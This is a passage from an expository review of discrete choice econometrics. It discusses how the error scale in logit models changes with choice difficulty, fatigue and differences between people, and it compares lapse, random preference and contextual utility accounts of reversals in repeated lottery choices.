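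Swait and Adamowicz expected the noise to be greatest at moderate difficulty. When one option clearly wins, even a person who makes little effort finds it. Harder choices need more effort than some people will give, so people's answers vary more. They argue that when the options are nearly identical, people perceive them as nearly identical too, and the noise falls again.

They fitted the model to ten data sets with between 567 and 13,955 choices each. Four recorded real choices of yogurt, canoeing sites, couriers and ways of getting to work in São Paulo. The other six were surveys about flats, moose-hunting sites, campsites and orange juice. The usual statistical test rejected a constant noise scale in eight of the ten. The two extra parameters raised the log-likelihood by 68 points for yogurt, 44 for one of the orange juice surveys and 41 for couriers, and by between 5 and 12 for flats,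 hunting sites and campsites.

In four of the eight data sets, noise was greatest at middling difficulty, as Swait and Adamowicz had predicted. In the other four, it fell steadily as the choice became harder. Noise did not simply grow with difficulty in any of the eight. To explain the steady fall, Swait and Adamowicz suggest that people may try harder when a decision looks complex, or that those four data sets contained too few easy choices to show noise rising at first.

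The estimated effects are large, and one is hard to believe because it implies that buyers can choose a product less often when it gets better. In the orange juice survey, the standard deviation of the noise was 4.4 times as large at its peak as at an entropy of 1.25, which is close to the maximum for four options. Suppose that three cartons are equally good and the fourth is better. If plain logit would give the fourth carton a 50% chance of being chosen, the fitted model gives it 70%. If the carton's lead is larger, so that plain logit would give it 87%, the fitted model gives it only 54%.

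A more likely explanation is that the model is fitting the shape of the noise. When a survey has a fixed number of options, entropy varies mainly with the gaps in utility. With two options it depends only on the gap, so letting the noise scale vary with entropy is the same as choosing a different link function. Noise that is larger in easy choices than in hard ones is then equivalent to heavy tails. At a utility gap of four, for instance, doubling the noise raises the worse option's share from 1.8% to 12%. The data sets in which noise fell with difficulty may therefore reflect heavy tails or lapses rather than people making more effort.

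### The number of options and the trade-offs between them

Entropy combines several kinds of difficulty. Caussade, Ortúzar and colleagues separated them in *Assessing the influence of design dimensions on stated choice experiment estimates* (2005) by systematically varying five features of a survey: the number of options, the number of attributes per option, the number of levels per attribute, the range of those levels, and the number of choices per person. All five affected the noise. None had a systematic effect on how much people were willing to pay, since a change in the noise scale raises or lowers all the weights together. DeShazo and Fermo examined how complexity affects the consistency of choices about nature reserves in Guatemala and Costa Rica in *Designing choice sets for stated preference methods* (2002).

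Conlon, Dellaert and van Soest (2001), in *Complexity and Accuracy in Consumer Choice*, reached a different conclusion about the number of options. They gave consumers 3, 4, 5 or 7 products to choose from, each with 3 or 7 attributes. Their model let tastes vary between people, so differences in taste were less likely to be mistaken for noise than in Swait and Adamowicz's model. The amount of information had no significant effect on how accurately people chose. Accuracy depended on the trade-offs, and was lower when the products' attributes varied a lot in appeal, when products that were strong on one attribute were weak on another, and when the products were close in total utility.

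The last of these results is weak evidence about noise because of how Conlon and colleagues measured accuracy. One of their measures divides the gain from a person's choice over a random choice by the gain from the best choice over a random choice. For two options under logit, this equals $2P - 1$, where $P$ is the probability of choosing the better one. The measure rises from 46% at a utility gap of one to 76% at a gap of two, even though the noise is the same. The effects of the trade-offs are better evidence because they show what happens when the same total advantage is made up differently.

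Economists call an option dominant if it is at least as good as the others on every attribute and better on at least one, so choosing it involves no trade-off. Bliemer, Rose and Chorus (2017), in *Detecting dominance in stated choice data and accounting for dominance-based scale differences*, asked 360 people to make 16 choices each between two routes that differed in travel time and toll. About 2,700 of the 5,760 choices included a dominant route, and people picked the other route in 75 of them, an error rate of 2.8%. No respondent consistently preferred slow and expensive routes, so most of these choices were probably lapses or protests.

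Bliemer and colleagues then let the noise scale depend on how close one option came to being dominant. The standard deviation of the noise was about a quarter smaller in choices with a dominant route than in the others, and the log-likelihood improved by 16 points. When they removed the 51 people who had picked a dominated route, the improvement rose to 108 points, and the noise in choices with a dominant route became at least 7 times smaller than in the rest. The second result is close to circular, because none of the remaining people had picked a dominated route, so the model was bound to find almost no noise in those choices.

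Difficulty can also push people towards a particular answer, such as the option of keeping things as they are, which many surveys include. *Uncovering context-induced status quo effects in choice experiments* (Oehlmann, Meyerhoff and colleagues) found that people chose this option more often when they faced more tasks, the attributes had a wider range or the alternatives were similar. They chose it less often when there were more alternatives, perhaps because they were more likely to find one that suited them. *Dispersion-induced status quo bias in pivot-designed choice experiment* (Cevenini, Notaro and colleagues) has since used a split sample to test two causes of this bias in surveys built around each respondent's present situation. A model that attributes all the effects of difficulty to the noise scale would miss this pull towards the status quo.

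We also don't know how well any of these measures captures the difficulty people feel. Researchers usually cannot observe that difficulty and have assumed that objective measures of complexity can stand in for it. The survey in *Subjective choice difficulty in stated choice tasks* instead asked respondents to rate how hard each choice was. People also differ in how much difficulty they seek out. Burton and Rigby (2012), in *The Self Selection of Complexity in Choice Experiments*, let respondents choose whether to see sets of 3, 4 or 6 options. About 30% chose the largest sets, and the people whose earlier answers had been least noisy were the most likely to do so. Hard tasks may therefore look less noisy than they are if respondents can pick their own tasks.

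### Fatigue and learning

A long survey could make answers noisier as people tire, or less noisy as they learn what the questions involve. The standard citation for fatigue is a 1994 study by Bradley and Daly, in which each person made as many as 16 choices between two options and the noise grew significantly from one choice to the next. But Bliemer and colleagues note that the first choice in that survey had a dominant option and a much higher scale parameter than the rest, meaning less noise. The first increase in noise therefore probably reflects an easy opening question more than tiredness, though that question cannot explain any later increase.

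Daly himself later helped to re-examine the question. Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012), in *Not bored yet*, review more than a dozen studies, and the results point in all directions:

- Phillips and colleagues found more noise in the last six of 12 tasks than in the first six.
- Adamowicz and colleagues found no change over 8 tasks, and Hole found none over 9.
- Holmes and Boyle found less noise in the fourth task than in the first.
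- Caussade and colleagues found that answers became more consistent over the first nine tasks and less consistent after that. Hu found the same pattern with a turning point after six.
- Bateman and colleagues found that the last of 16 tasks gave the most reliable answers.
- Bech and colleagues assigned people different numbers of tasks. Those with 17 tasks were slightly noisier than those with 5, and those with 9 were less noisy than those with 5.

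Many of these surveys may have shown everyone the tasks in the same order, which would mix up the effect of a task's position with that of its content. Hess and colleagues therefore used five surveys that shuffled the order for each respondent. About 7,200 people in Britain, Denmark, Australia and the United States made between 8 and 16 choices each. The researchers gave each position in the sequence its own scale parameter and looked for a trend.

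None of the surveys showed a steady rise in noise. In one of three samples of drivers in Atlanta, the noise fell after the fourth choice, which suggests learning. Among commuters in Sydney, 15 extra scale parameters improved the log-likelihood by only 8 points, which is well within what chance would produce. In a second Australian city they improved it by 24 points, which is statistically significant, but again the noise did not increase over the survey. Allowing for the differences in noise had practically no effect on estimates of what people would pay to save time.

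The weight that people gave to particular features did change. In several samples they became more sensitive to tolls, costs or travel time as the survey went on, and less inclined to favour an option because of its label or its place on the page. Hess and colleagues interpret this as people discovering what they want.

These results do not rule out fatigue. In Bliemer and colleagues' survey, 40 people picked a dominated route exactly once, mostly near the end of their 16 choices. A test for a trend in the overall noise scale could easily miss a small rise in lapses. We also can't tell from surveys of up to 16 questions what happens after hundreds.

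### Changing noise or the wrong utility function

All of these estimates of the noise scale assume a formula for systematic utility, and an error in that formula can look like a change in noise. The model with multiplied errors is the clearest example. We can describe it as utility that falls linearly with cost and noise that grows with cost, or as constant noise and utility that falls with the logarithm of cost, so that an extra minute matters less on a long trip. Both descriptions give exactly the same choice probabilities, so we can't tell which is right, however many choices we observe. The gain of 766 points for Danish drivers is strong evidence that ratios predict their choices better than differences do, but it isn't specific evidence about noise.

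Response times might distinguish the two descriptions. If noise grows with trip length, people typically perceive larger gaps between options on long trips, so they should decide faster than on short ones. If utility is logarithmic and noise is constant, a ten-minute difference makes a smaller gap on a long trip, so they should decide more slowly. This test assumes that people take the same time to resolve a given gap regardless of trip length.

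In the Danish data from Hess and colleagues' study, low noise did not always mean careful choice. Many people who were not commuters picked the option on the left in the first question, which made their answers easy to predict even though travel time had no significant effect on them. The habit faded in later questions. The model included a preference for the left-hand option but kept it constant throughout the survey, so the change showed up in the scale parameter instead. The parameter was high for the first question and fell sharply at the second, as if people had tired after a single answer.

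Swait and Adamowicz assume that everyone has the same tastes, and they acknowledge that some of the effect they attribute to noise may come from differences in taste. They add that differences in noise can also look like differences in taste. In an earlier study of three market segments, tastes seemed to differ completely until the researchers allowed for differences in noise, and then the segments turned out to share some tastes.

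The estimated effect of the number of options also depends on the assumed shape of the noise. If errors are left-skewed and stay the same size as the set grows, people can look more consistent in larger sets under a logit model.

Randomizing the order of the questions removes much of the problem. If every question is equally likely to appear at every position, a mistake in the utility formula affects early and late choices alike, so it is unlikely to explain a steady trend in the noise scale. The evidence on survey length is therefore the most trustworthy on how tasks affect noise, and it shows the smallest effects. The evidence on trip length and on the closeness of options shows much larger effects, but a mistake in the utility formula could more easily explain them, because the features that are supposed to change the noise also determine the utilities.

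## Are some people noisier than others?

In most choice surveys, a few people answer as if only one feature mattered, and a few answer as if none of them did. People in the second group may be careless, so that large errors outweigh their tastes, or they may care little about the listed features. Since the late 1990s, the marketing researcher Jordan Louviere and others have argued that many apparent differences in taste are differences in noise scale.

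### The case for unequal noise

The standard way to model differences between people is mixed logit. In this logit model, each person has their own weights on the features, and the analyst estimates how those weights are distributed. Most applications assume a normal distribution, and many also assume that a person's weight on one feature is unrelated to their weight on another.

Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, added a noise scale that differs between people. In their model, person $n$ chooses by the logit formula with the weights

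$$\beta_n = \sigma_n \beta + \gamma\,\eta_n + (1-\gamma)\,\sigma_n \eta_n$$

Here $\beta$ holds the average weights, and $\eta_n$ is the person's departure from them, which follows a normal distribution. The positive number $\sigma_n$ scales all the average weights together, so a high $\sigma_n$ means little noise. It follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm is normal, with a mean of one. The parameter $\gamma$ controls how much $\sigma_n$ also scales the personal departures, from fully at $\gamma = 0$ to not at all at $\gamma = 1$.

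The model reduces to mixed logit if $\sigma_n$ is 1 for everybody. If $\eta_n$ is zero for everybody, people agree on the relative importance of the features and differ only in noise.

Fiebig and colleagues fitted all three models to ten surveys with between 2,528 and 21,856 choices each. Three were about medical tests, one about mobile phones, and two each about pizza delivery, holidays and charge cards. They compared the models using the Bayes and consistent Akaike criteria, which reward a high log-likelihood and penalize each extra parameter. A model with varying noise scored better than mixed logit on both criteria in all ten surveys. The generalized model scored best in seven, and the model in which people differ mainly in noise scored best in the other three. Mixed logit scored slightly better on the ordinary Akaike criterion, which has a lighter penalty, in the two charge card surveys.

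One of the pizza surveys shows that the better fit came from people at two extremes. In that survey, 328 people each made 32 choices between two delivery services. When the services differed in freshness, 24 people always chose the one with fresher ingredients, and 27 people always chose the cheaper one. At the other extreme, a coin toss predicted some people's answers better than mixed logit did. Mixed logit with normal weights tends to produce too few people of either kind.

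Suppose that one of two identical services switches to fresh ingredients and raises its price by $4. The generalized model predicts that 8% of people are almost certain to choose it, 5% are almost certain not to, and 14% still have about a 50% chance of choosing it. Mixed logit puts almost nobody at either extreme and 8% at about 50%. But the two models forecast nearly the same total demand. For example, both predict that about 39% of people would choose a service that offered gourmet pizza for $4 more.

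A survey of 210 Ashkenazi Jews about genetic tests shows how much the evidence that some people are noisier than others depends on which models are compared. In the table, "correlated" means that the model allows a person's weights on different features to be related.

| Model | Parameters | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Logit, same weights for everyone | 11 | −3,717 |
| Logit with varying noise | 12 | −3,223 |
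| Mixed logit, uncorrelated | 22 | −2,753 |
| Generalized model, uncorrelated | 24 | −2,744 |
| Mixed logit, correlated | 77 | −2,500 |
| Generalized model, correlated | 79 | −2,480 |

Letting the noise level vary from person to person raises the log-likelihood by 494 points when nothing else in the model differs between people, but by only 9 or 20 points when the model also lets their tastes differ.

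### Two travellers and two features

The main objection to this work is that choices cannot tell a noisy person from a person with weak tastes. Consider a traveller who chooses between two routes. Let $b_t$ be the weight on a minute, $b_c$ the weight on a dollar and $s$ the noise scale. If route 1 saves $T$ minutes and $C$ dollars, the logit probability of choosing it is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_t T + b_c C)/s}}$$

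The three quantities appear only as the ratios $b_t/s$ and $b_c/s$. The next table compares a traveller whose choices follow time and cost closely with one whose choices follow them loosely, and gives two explanations for the second traveller's behaviour.

| | $b_t$ | $b_c$ | $s$ | $b_t/s$ | $b_c/s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Ben, if he is noisier | 0.2 | 1 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
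| Ben, if his tastes are weaker | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

If route 1 saves ten minutes and costs \$1 more, Ann takes it 73% of the time. Ben takes it 56% of the time under either explanation, and the two explanations give the same probabilities for every other pair of routes. Under both, Ben values his time at 20 cents a minute, the same as Ann.

If Ben's ratios were instead 0.05 and 0.5, a minute would be worth 10 cents to him. We would then know that his tastes differ from Ann's, because more noise would shrink both ratios by the same proportion. But we still could not tell how noisy he is, because multiplying his weights and his noise scale by the same positive number leaves his choices unchanged.

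*Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (Hess, 2026) gives an example in which richer travellers would pay twice as much as poorer ones to save a minute of travel. They may care half as much about a dollar, or twice as much about a minute. If everyone is equally noisy, choices can distinguish these explanations, because people who care more about a minute follow travel times more closely. If the noise can vary with income, choices can no longer distinguish them.

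Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* (2012), point out that mixed logit already covers differences in noise, as long as the weights can be correlated. Ann has high ratios for both features and Ben has low ones. A mixed logit in which half the people have the ratios (0.2, 1) and half have (0.05, 0.25) describes a population of people like these exactly, without a separate noise term.

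Suppose some people put a weight of 0.05 on a minute and 0.25 on a dollar, while others put 0.2 and 1, so everyone would pay 20 cents to save a minute. A model with uncorrelated weights cannot describe this population, because it would add people with weights of 0.2 and 0.25, who would pay 80 cents, and people with weights of 0.05 and 1, who would pay 5 cents. Multiplying all of a person's weights by a common factor lets them rise and fall together, so it will improve the fit whenever the weights are positively related, whatever the reason.

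The weights people place on different features can be correlated for many reasons other than noise. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, mention anglers who care more than most about both the fish and the scenery, and appliance buyers who respond strongly to both rebates and cheap loans. With ten features, a full mixed logit has 45 correlations between weights, while the generalized model, as most researchers apply it, represents them all with one parameter. Hess and Train conclude that this parameter captures every source of correlation, not just noise.

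They also object to how Fiebig and colleagues treated the model's constants, which represent a general liking for an option apart from its listed features. Extra noise should shrink a person's constants along with the other weights. But when Fiebig and colleagues multiplied the constants by $\sigma_n$, the estimates often grew absurdly large, so they left the constants unscaled. They reasoned that people can disagree about whether an option is attractive at all but mostly agree that a lower price is better. This reasoning is sensible, but leaving the constants unscaled means that $\sigma_n$ is not strictly a noise scale in the surveys with constants.

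### What the better fit measures

Fiebig and colleagues also compared their generalized model with a fully correlated mixed logit, and in the genetic testing survey the generalized model still gained 20 points. The shape of the weights' distribution can explain that gain, but correlation between the weights cannot. The product of a normal and a lognormal variable has heavier tails than a normal variable and can be skewed, so the generalized model allows for more people with extreme weights, even if everyone is equally noisy.

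Hess and Rose tested this explanation on 17,020 choices that 2,197 people in Denmark made between routes differing only in time and cost. They fitted correlated mixed logits with and without a separate lognormal noise term.

| Distribution of the weights | Without a noise term | With a noise term | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | −9,654.0 | −9,347.3 | 306.7 |
| Lognormal | −9,326.7 | −9,323.9 | 2.8 |

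With normal weights, adding the noise term improves the fit, and there seem to be large differences in noise between people. With lognormal weights, the improvement nearly vanishes, because a lognormal weight multiplied by a lognormal noise term is still lognormal. The two models in the bottom row are therefore formally the same, and Hess and Rose attribute the remaining difference in fit to simulation error in the estimation. The lognormal model without a noise term also fits better than the normal model with one.

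The Danish data show that people differ in more than noise. A model in which only the noise varied between people beat ordinary logit by 1,121 points, but the correlated lognormal model beat it by another 931. Attributing all the variation to noise also lowered the estimated value of an hour's travel time from 38 kroner to 9.

Simulations by Fiebig and colleagues had suggested that the Bayes criterion could reliably detect whether noise varied, since it was right in 68 of 80 runs. But in every run with constant noise, the weights were normally distributed. The simulations therefore did not cover the case that Hess and Rose have in mind, in which everyone is equally noisy but the weights are not normally distributed.

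A later comparison supports Hess and Rose's explanation. In *Comparing Alternative Models of Heterogeneity in Consumer Choice Behavior* (2012), Keane and Wasi compared six models of how consumers differ. None was best in every case, but three usually beat mixed logit with normal weights: the generalized model, a mixture of several normal distributions, and a model that stops features such as quality from having a negative weight. The last two have no separate noise term, so a model can get much of the improvement by dropping the single normal distribution.

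Fiebig and colleagues acknowledge that varying noise and varying weights are two ways to describe the same thing. Their ten surveys are good evidence that more people have extreme weights than a normal distribution predicts, but not that noise is the cause.

The extremes may also result partly from the survey format. *The Structure of Consumer Taste Heterogeneity in Revealed vs. Stated Preference Data* (Keane and Wasi, 2013) compared an Australian pizza delivery survey with records of households' frozen pizza purchases. People who follow one or two features and people who choose almost at random were both much less common in the purchase records. The products and buyers also differed, so the survey format may not explain the whole gap. But survey respondents have less reason to weigh every feature, because they don't have to pay for or eat what they choose.

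### Telling noise from taste

Repeating a question separates passing noise from lasting tastes, including tastes for features that the survey left out. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) reports that in an experiment with snacks, most subjects gave the same answers to two questions in all ten repetitions. Nine of them consistently ranked fruit snacks above 3 Musketeers and 3 Musketeers above M&M's, while six consistently ranked them in the opposite order. Pooled, these 15 people's answers would split 60% to 40%, even though each person answered consistently.

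Without such repetition, group totals reveal little. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) considers experiments that record the share of people who choose a safe option over a risky one and the share who value the safe option more highly. Even under strong assumptions about tastes and noise, half of all possible combinations of the two shares fit the theory. Researchers who collect both a choice and a valuation from each person can separate differences in taste from noise, but only with further assumptions, such as that tastes and noise are normally distributed and independent.

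If Ben reverses himself when asked again, he may be careless or he may hardly mind which route he takes. Repeating the question can't distinguish the two, because the rate of reversals also depends only on the ratio of taste to noise. To tell them apart, the analyst needs a measure other than the choices themselves.

Differences in attention may explain why some people's choices are noisier than others'. Hess and Stathopoulos (2013), in *Linking response quality to survey engagement*, treat a respondent's engagement as a hidden trait that affects both the noise in their choices and other signs of engagement with the survey. They found a strong link between the two, so part of the variation between people is related to noise. They advise against predicting noise directly from response times or respondents' own reports of understanding, because these measures are inaccurate and whatever makes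 a person's choices noisy may also change how long that person takes to respond.

Some surveys ask people how certain they are after each choice. *Choice certainty and deliberative thinking in discrete choice experiments* (Regier, Sicsic and Watson, 2019) reviews three studies that used the answers to predict noise, and all three found less noise in the more certain choices. That fits the idea that noise is unequal, but other studies found that certainty also rises with the utility gap between the options. A respondent who reports doubt may therefore find the options about equally good, rather than be choosing carelessly.

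Regier and colleagues suspect that many people who are certain about everything answer quickly, without much thought. They examined surveys of 812 French women about breast cancer screening and 1,200 Canadians about genetic test results. Respondents whose certainty was high on average but varied from question to question took longer, relied less on shortcuts and chose more consistently. An analyst who used only average certainty would count some careless respondents as careful.

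Personal characteristics have been less useful so far. Fiebig and colleagues had little success explaining differences in $\sigma_n$ using the respondents' known characteristics and the complexity of the tasks.

### How pooling produces heavy tails

Unequal noise matters for the shape of the link function as well. Suppose that everyone in a population agrees on the utility gap $d$ between two options and follows a logit model. Half of them have a slope of 2, meaning that the model multiplies the gap by 2, and the other half are noisier and have a slope of 0.25. The share of the whole population that chooses the better option is

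$$P(d) = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-2d}} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.25d}}$$

The share choosing the better option at a gap of 1 is the average of 0.88 and 0.56, or 0.72. At a gap of 4, it is the average of 0.9997 and 0.73, or 0.865. An analyst who fits a single logit curve to the share at a gap of 1 gets a slope of 0.95, which matches no one in the population, and predicts a share of 0.978 at a gap of 4. The next table shows the share choosing the worse option and adds a Cauchy link fitted to the same share at a gap of 1.

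| Utility gap | Pooled population | Single logit | Cauchy link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9% | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| 2 | 19.8% | 13.0% | 17.2% |
| 4 | 13.5% | 2.2% | 9.3% |
| 8 | 6.0% | 0.05% | 4.7% |
| 16 | 0.9% | less than 0.001% | 2.4% |

Once the gap reaches 4, the careful half almost never choose the worse option. Nearly all the contrary choices then come from the noisy half, who choose the worse option at a rate that falls slowly as the gap grows. Up to a gap of 8, the pooled curve has an even heavier tail than the Cauchy link. It drops below the Cauchy link only at larger gaps, where few surveys have much data. A robit model fitted to such a population would probably have very few degrees of freedom, even though no individual's noise has heavier tails than logit's.

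Heavy tails and unequal noise can therefore be two descriptions of the same pattern. This may be true of the low degrees of freedom in the London travel data and the varying $\sigma_n$ in the ten surveys. An analyst who finds both heavy tails and unequal noise in one data set should not count them as separate discoveries. The pattern could also be described as unequal strength of taste, since a slope of 0.25 can result from weak tastes as easily as from strong noise.

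Several choices from each person can show whether individuals have heavy-tailed noise or the tails come from mixing people with different amounts of noise. Suppose each person makes ten choices at a gap of 4. If everyone had the same heavy-tailed noise, each person would choose the worse option 13.5% of the time, and 24% of people would never choose it. In the half-and-half population, 52% would never choose it, and the noisy half would make nearly all the choices of the worse option. The London data have only about 2.4 trips per person, so they would allow only a weak version of this test.

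## What do repeated laboratory choices show?

In a laboratory, economists can ask the same person the same question more than once, which travel surveys rarely do. The question is usually a choice between two lotteries, each a short list of money prizes with stated probabilities. The experimenter knows as much about the lotteries as the subject does, so the error term doesn't include unobserved factors like the crowded bus or heavy parcel that can affect a travel choice. Comparing a person's answers to the same question also removes lasting differences in taste between people, so a changed answer is mostly noise within the person.

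### Asking twice

In *An Experimental Measurement of Utility*, Mosteller and Nogee (1951) repeatedly offered people the same bets. How often a subject accepted a bet rose gradually with the prize instead of jumping from never to always at some threshold. They treated a subject as indifferent at the prize where he accepted the bet half the time.

*Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data* (Hey and Orme, 1994) reports the data set that later researchers have used most. Eighty people chose one lottery from each of 100 pairs, then chose from the same pairs again on another day. The prizes were £0, £10, £20 and £30. In this and similar experiments, people commonly change their answers to between 15% and 30% of the repeated questions, and many answers change even when the questions are repeated only minutes later.

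If a person's two answers to the same question are independent, a switching rate of 15% means that they pick their usual favourite 92% of the time, and a rate of 30% means 82%. But these rates are averages over many questions. A rate of 25% could also come from a person who chooses at random on half the questions and always gives the same answer on the rest, so we can learn little from the average about how noise depends on the utility gap.

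Hey and Orme's subjects could also say they were indifferent, but did so in only 2.7% of responses, so most people who reversed themselves had stated a definite preference both times. Choices between snacks seem more consistent, since most subjects in the snack experiment described earlier gave the same answers in all ten repetitions. This is probably because people have to work out how much they like a lottery, but already know whether they like M&M's.

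In a later experiment, 53 people made 500 lottery choices each. Some became more consistent with practice, but the rest stayed about as noisy as at the start.

### Four accounts of a reversal

Economists usually start from expected utility, in which a person values a lottery at the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. A common formula for the utility of a prize $z$ is

$$u(z) = \frac{z^{1-\rho}}{1-\rho}$$

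where $\rho$ measures risk aversion. At $\rho = 0$ only the average prize matters. As $\rho$ rises, the curve flattens, and the person gives up more money on average to avoid risk. At $\rho = 1$ the formula breaks down and the logarithm of $z$ takes its place.

Let $S$ be the safer lottery and $T$ the riskier one, with expected utilities $V_S$ and $V_T$. The constant-variance model is the ordinary random utility model with one noise scale $s$ for every pair:

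$$P(S) = F\!\left(\frac{V_S - V_T}{s}\right)$$

A pure lapse model has no noise in utility at all. The person picks the better lottery except in a share $\lambda$ of choices, which they make at random:

$$P(S) = \begin{cases} 1 - \lambda/2 & \text{if } V_S > V_T \\ \lambda/2 & \text{if } V_S < V_T \end{cases}$$

In a random preference model the person calculates perfectly, but their taste for risk changes from one occasion to the next. It is as if they drew a value of $\rho$ from an urn before each choice:

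$$P(S) = \Pr\big(V_S(\rho) > V_T(\rho)\big)$$

The economist Nathaniel Wilcox proposed a model called contextual utility, in which the noise grows with the range of the prizes on offer:

$$P(S) = F\!\left(\frac{V_S - V_T}{s\,[\,u(z_{\max}) - u(z_{\min})\,]}\right)$$

Here $z_{\max}$ and $z_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest prizes in the pair.

For example, suppose Dan has a $\rho$ of 0.5 and chooses between £100 for certain and a gamble with equal chances of £50 and £150. The certain £100 has a utility of 20 and the gamble 19.32, so the gap is 0.68. With logistic noise and $s = 0.4$, he takes the £100 in 85% of cases and would switch on 26% of repetitions, which is within the usual range. The next table adds two more choices, using a lapse rate of 4% for the lapse model and values of $\rho$ spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.9 for random preferences.

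| Share choosing the option named first | Constant variance | Lapses only | Random preferences | Random preferences with lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £100 for certain, or the gamble | 85% | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| £90 for certain, or the gamble | 30% | 2% | 19% | 21% |
| The gamble with a 55% chance of £150, or the gamble with a 50% chance | 78% | 98% | 100% | 98% |

If we set contextual utility's noise scale to match the 85%, it gives the same figures as the constant-variance model, because the prizes range from £50 to £150 in all three choices.

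If lapses were the only source of noise, how often Dan takes the certain amount would drop suddenly as that amount falls. Mosteller and Nogee's gradual curves contradict that. Random preferences produce a gradual change for some pairs and none for others. Dan never turns down the £100, because the gamble has the same average prize and he is always at least slightly averse to risk. If the certain amount is £90, his choice varies, because it depends on whether his $\rho$ is above or below about 0.74 at that moment.

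### When one lottery is plainly better

In the last row of the table, both gambles pay £150 or £50, but one has a higher chance of paying £150. Anyone who prefers more money to less should choose that one, whatever they think about risk. Economists say that it first-order stochastically dominates the other. Such pairs are useful because the experimenter knows the right answer without estimating anyone's tastes.

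Under constant variance, Dan gets this question wrong 22% of the time, because the better gamble's utility is only 0.52 higher and the model predicts the same error rate for any gap of that size. Real subjects make this mistake far less often. *Stochastically more risk averse* (Wilcox, 2007) notes that constant-variance models are well known to predict the rarity of these mistakes poorly. People apparently notice that one lottery is better without comparing the two utilities, much as the drivers in the earlier route survey rarely picked a road that was both slower and more expensive.

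The random preference model has the opposite fault of predicting no mistakes at all, because every utility curve in the urn rises with money and so every draw favours the better gamble. A single mistake in the data would make the log-likelihood minus infinity. Adding lapses solves this by raising the probability of a mistake from zero to $\lambda/2$.

Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden (2002), in *A microeconometric test of alternative stochastic theories of risky choice*, compared these models on two samples of 46 people who each faced 90 pairs. They combined constant-variance noise, random preferences and lapses in various ways with two theories of preference. Random preferences with lapses fit best. Lapses became less frequent as subjects gained experience, which suggests that some came from unfamiliarity with the task.

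Lapses also show up in experiments where no pair has a plainly better option. Wilcox cites a 2001 study by Moffatt and Peters that found significant evidence of lapses in data from one such experiment, by Hey and Orme.

Some mistakes are too large for a constant-variance model to explain. *Structural Analyses of Behavioral Errors* (Hakim, 2022) uses an experiment on a representative sample of 413 Danish adults, 182 of whom repeated it six months later. Four questions offered a choice between two certain amounts, such as 2,000 or 3,850 kroner. People took the smaller amount 115 times. A logit model that fits the closer choices, with no allowance for lapses, would give such a mistake almost no chance. So the same model predicts too many small mistakes and too few large ones.

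Only 48 people made those 115 mistakes. If everyone were equally likely to slip, about 100 people would have made them. So a few Danes either accounted for most of the lapses or had misunderstood the task. But Wilcox found no evidence that lapse rates differ between people in the experiment with 500 choices each. His subjects had much more practice, and a sample of the whole adult population probably varies more in attention and understanding than volunteers for such a long experiment.

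Researchers often exclude these mistakes. Hakim omitted the questions with two certain amounts from his analysis, partly because one of his models could not assign a probability to the mistakes. Drichoutis and Lusk (2012), in *Judging statistical models of individual decision making under risk*, asked 100 students in Greece a similar question as a test of understanding and dropped the 16 who failed it. Such exclusions are reasonable in a study of attitudes to risk, but the remaining data will understate how often people lapse.

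### Dividing by the range of the prizes

Wilcox did not set out to fit data better. He had noticed that the constant-variance model can make a more risk-averse person less likely to choose the safe option. Take Clara, who is more averse to risk than Dan. Her $\rho$ is 1, so her utility is the logarithm of the prize. For the choice between £100 and the gamble, the two models give these results:

| | Dan ($\rho = 0.5$) | Clara ($\rho = 1$) |
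|---|---|---|
| Utility gap in favour of £100 | 0.681 | 0.144 |
| Share choosing £100, constant variance with $s = 0.4$ | 85% | 59% |
| Utility of £150 minus utility of £50 | 10.35 | 1.10 |
| Gap divided by that range | 0.066 | 0.131 |
| Share choosing £100, contextual utility with $s = 0.0386$ | 85% | 97% |

Clara's gap is smaller only because the logarithm is a flatter curve, which makes all differences small. If we divide each person's gap by the range of their own utilities, Clara's preference for the £100 is twice as strong as Dan's. Contextual utility uses this ratio, and Wilcox proves that for a given noise scale it always makes the more risk-averse person more likely to choose the safer of two lotteries with equal average prizes.

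Utility has no natural unit, so we could try to repair the model by multiplying Clara's utilities by ten or, equivalently, giving her a smaller noise scale. To examine this repair, Wilcox estimated $\rho$ and a personal noise scale on the raw utility scale for each of the 53 people with 500 choices. The more risk-averse people had smaller noise scales, and the pattern was close to what we would see if everyone's utility curve had the same slope at £69. Giving everyone the same slope at £69 just about works for the prizes in that experiment, which ran from £0 to £150. It fails for a choice among prizes of £100, £150 and £200, where the curves of very risk-averse people are so flat that the model predicts they will choose almost at random. Matching the slopes at any other fixed amount fails in the same way once the smallest prize is large enough.

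The idea of dividing by a range comes from experiments on perception. In the 1950s, psychologists played tones to listeners and asked them to identify each one. Listeners confused the same tones more often when the whole set covered a wider range. In much of the later work, the standard deviation of the errors was roughly proportional to the range.

If we multiply all the prizes by five, Dan's share for the certain prize rises from 85% to 98% under constant variance, since his utility gap more than doubles. Under contextual utility it stays at 85%, because the range grows by the same factor. Experimenters who raise the stakes to get less noisy answers might therefore gain very little. If we instead keep the original prizes and replace 1% of each lottery with a 1% chance of £1,000, the added chance is the same in both options, so it gives Dan no reason to change his mind. His share is 84%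 under constant variance but 59% under contextual utility, because the range now extends to £1,000. It seems doubtful that an unlikely prize common to both options would add so much noise, and this would be a good test of the model.

Contextual utility also breaks the rule that one link function applies to every pair. In Wilcox's example, a person who cares only about the average prize compares three lotteries in pairs. C averages 162, with prizes from 0 to 200; D averages 160, with prizes from 100 to 300; and E averages 150, with prizes from 100 to 400. With Dan's noise scale, the person picks D over E 70% of the time but C over E only 68% of the time, although C is better than D. C and E together span a wider range of prizes than D and E, and the extra noise outweighs C's small advantage over D. Using such triples to measure the tails of the noise, as in the three-option test described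 earlier, would give a misleading answer.

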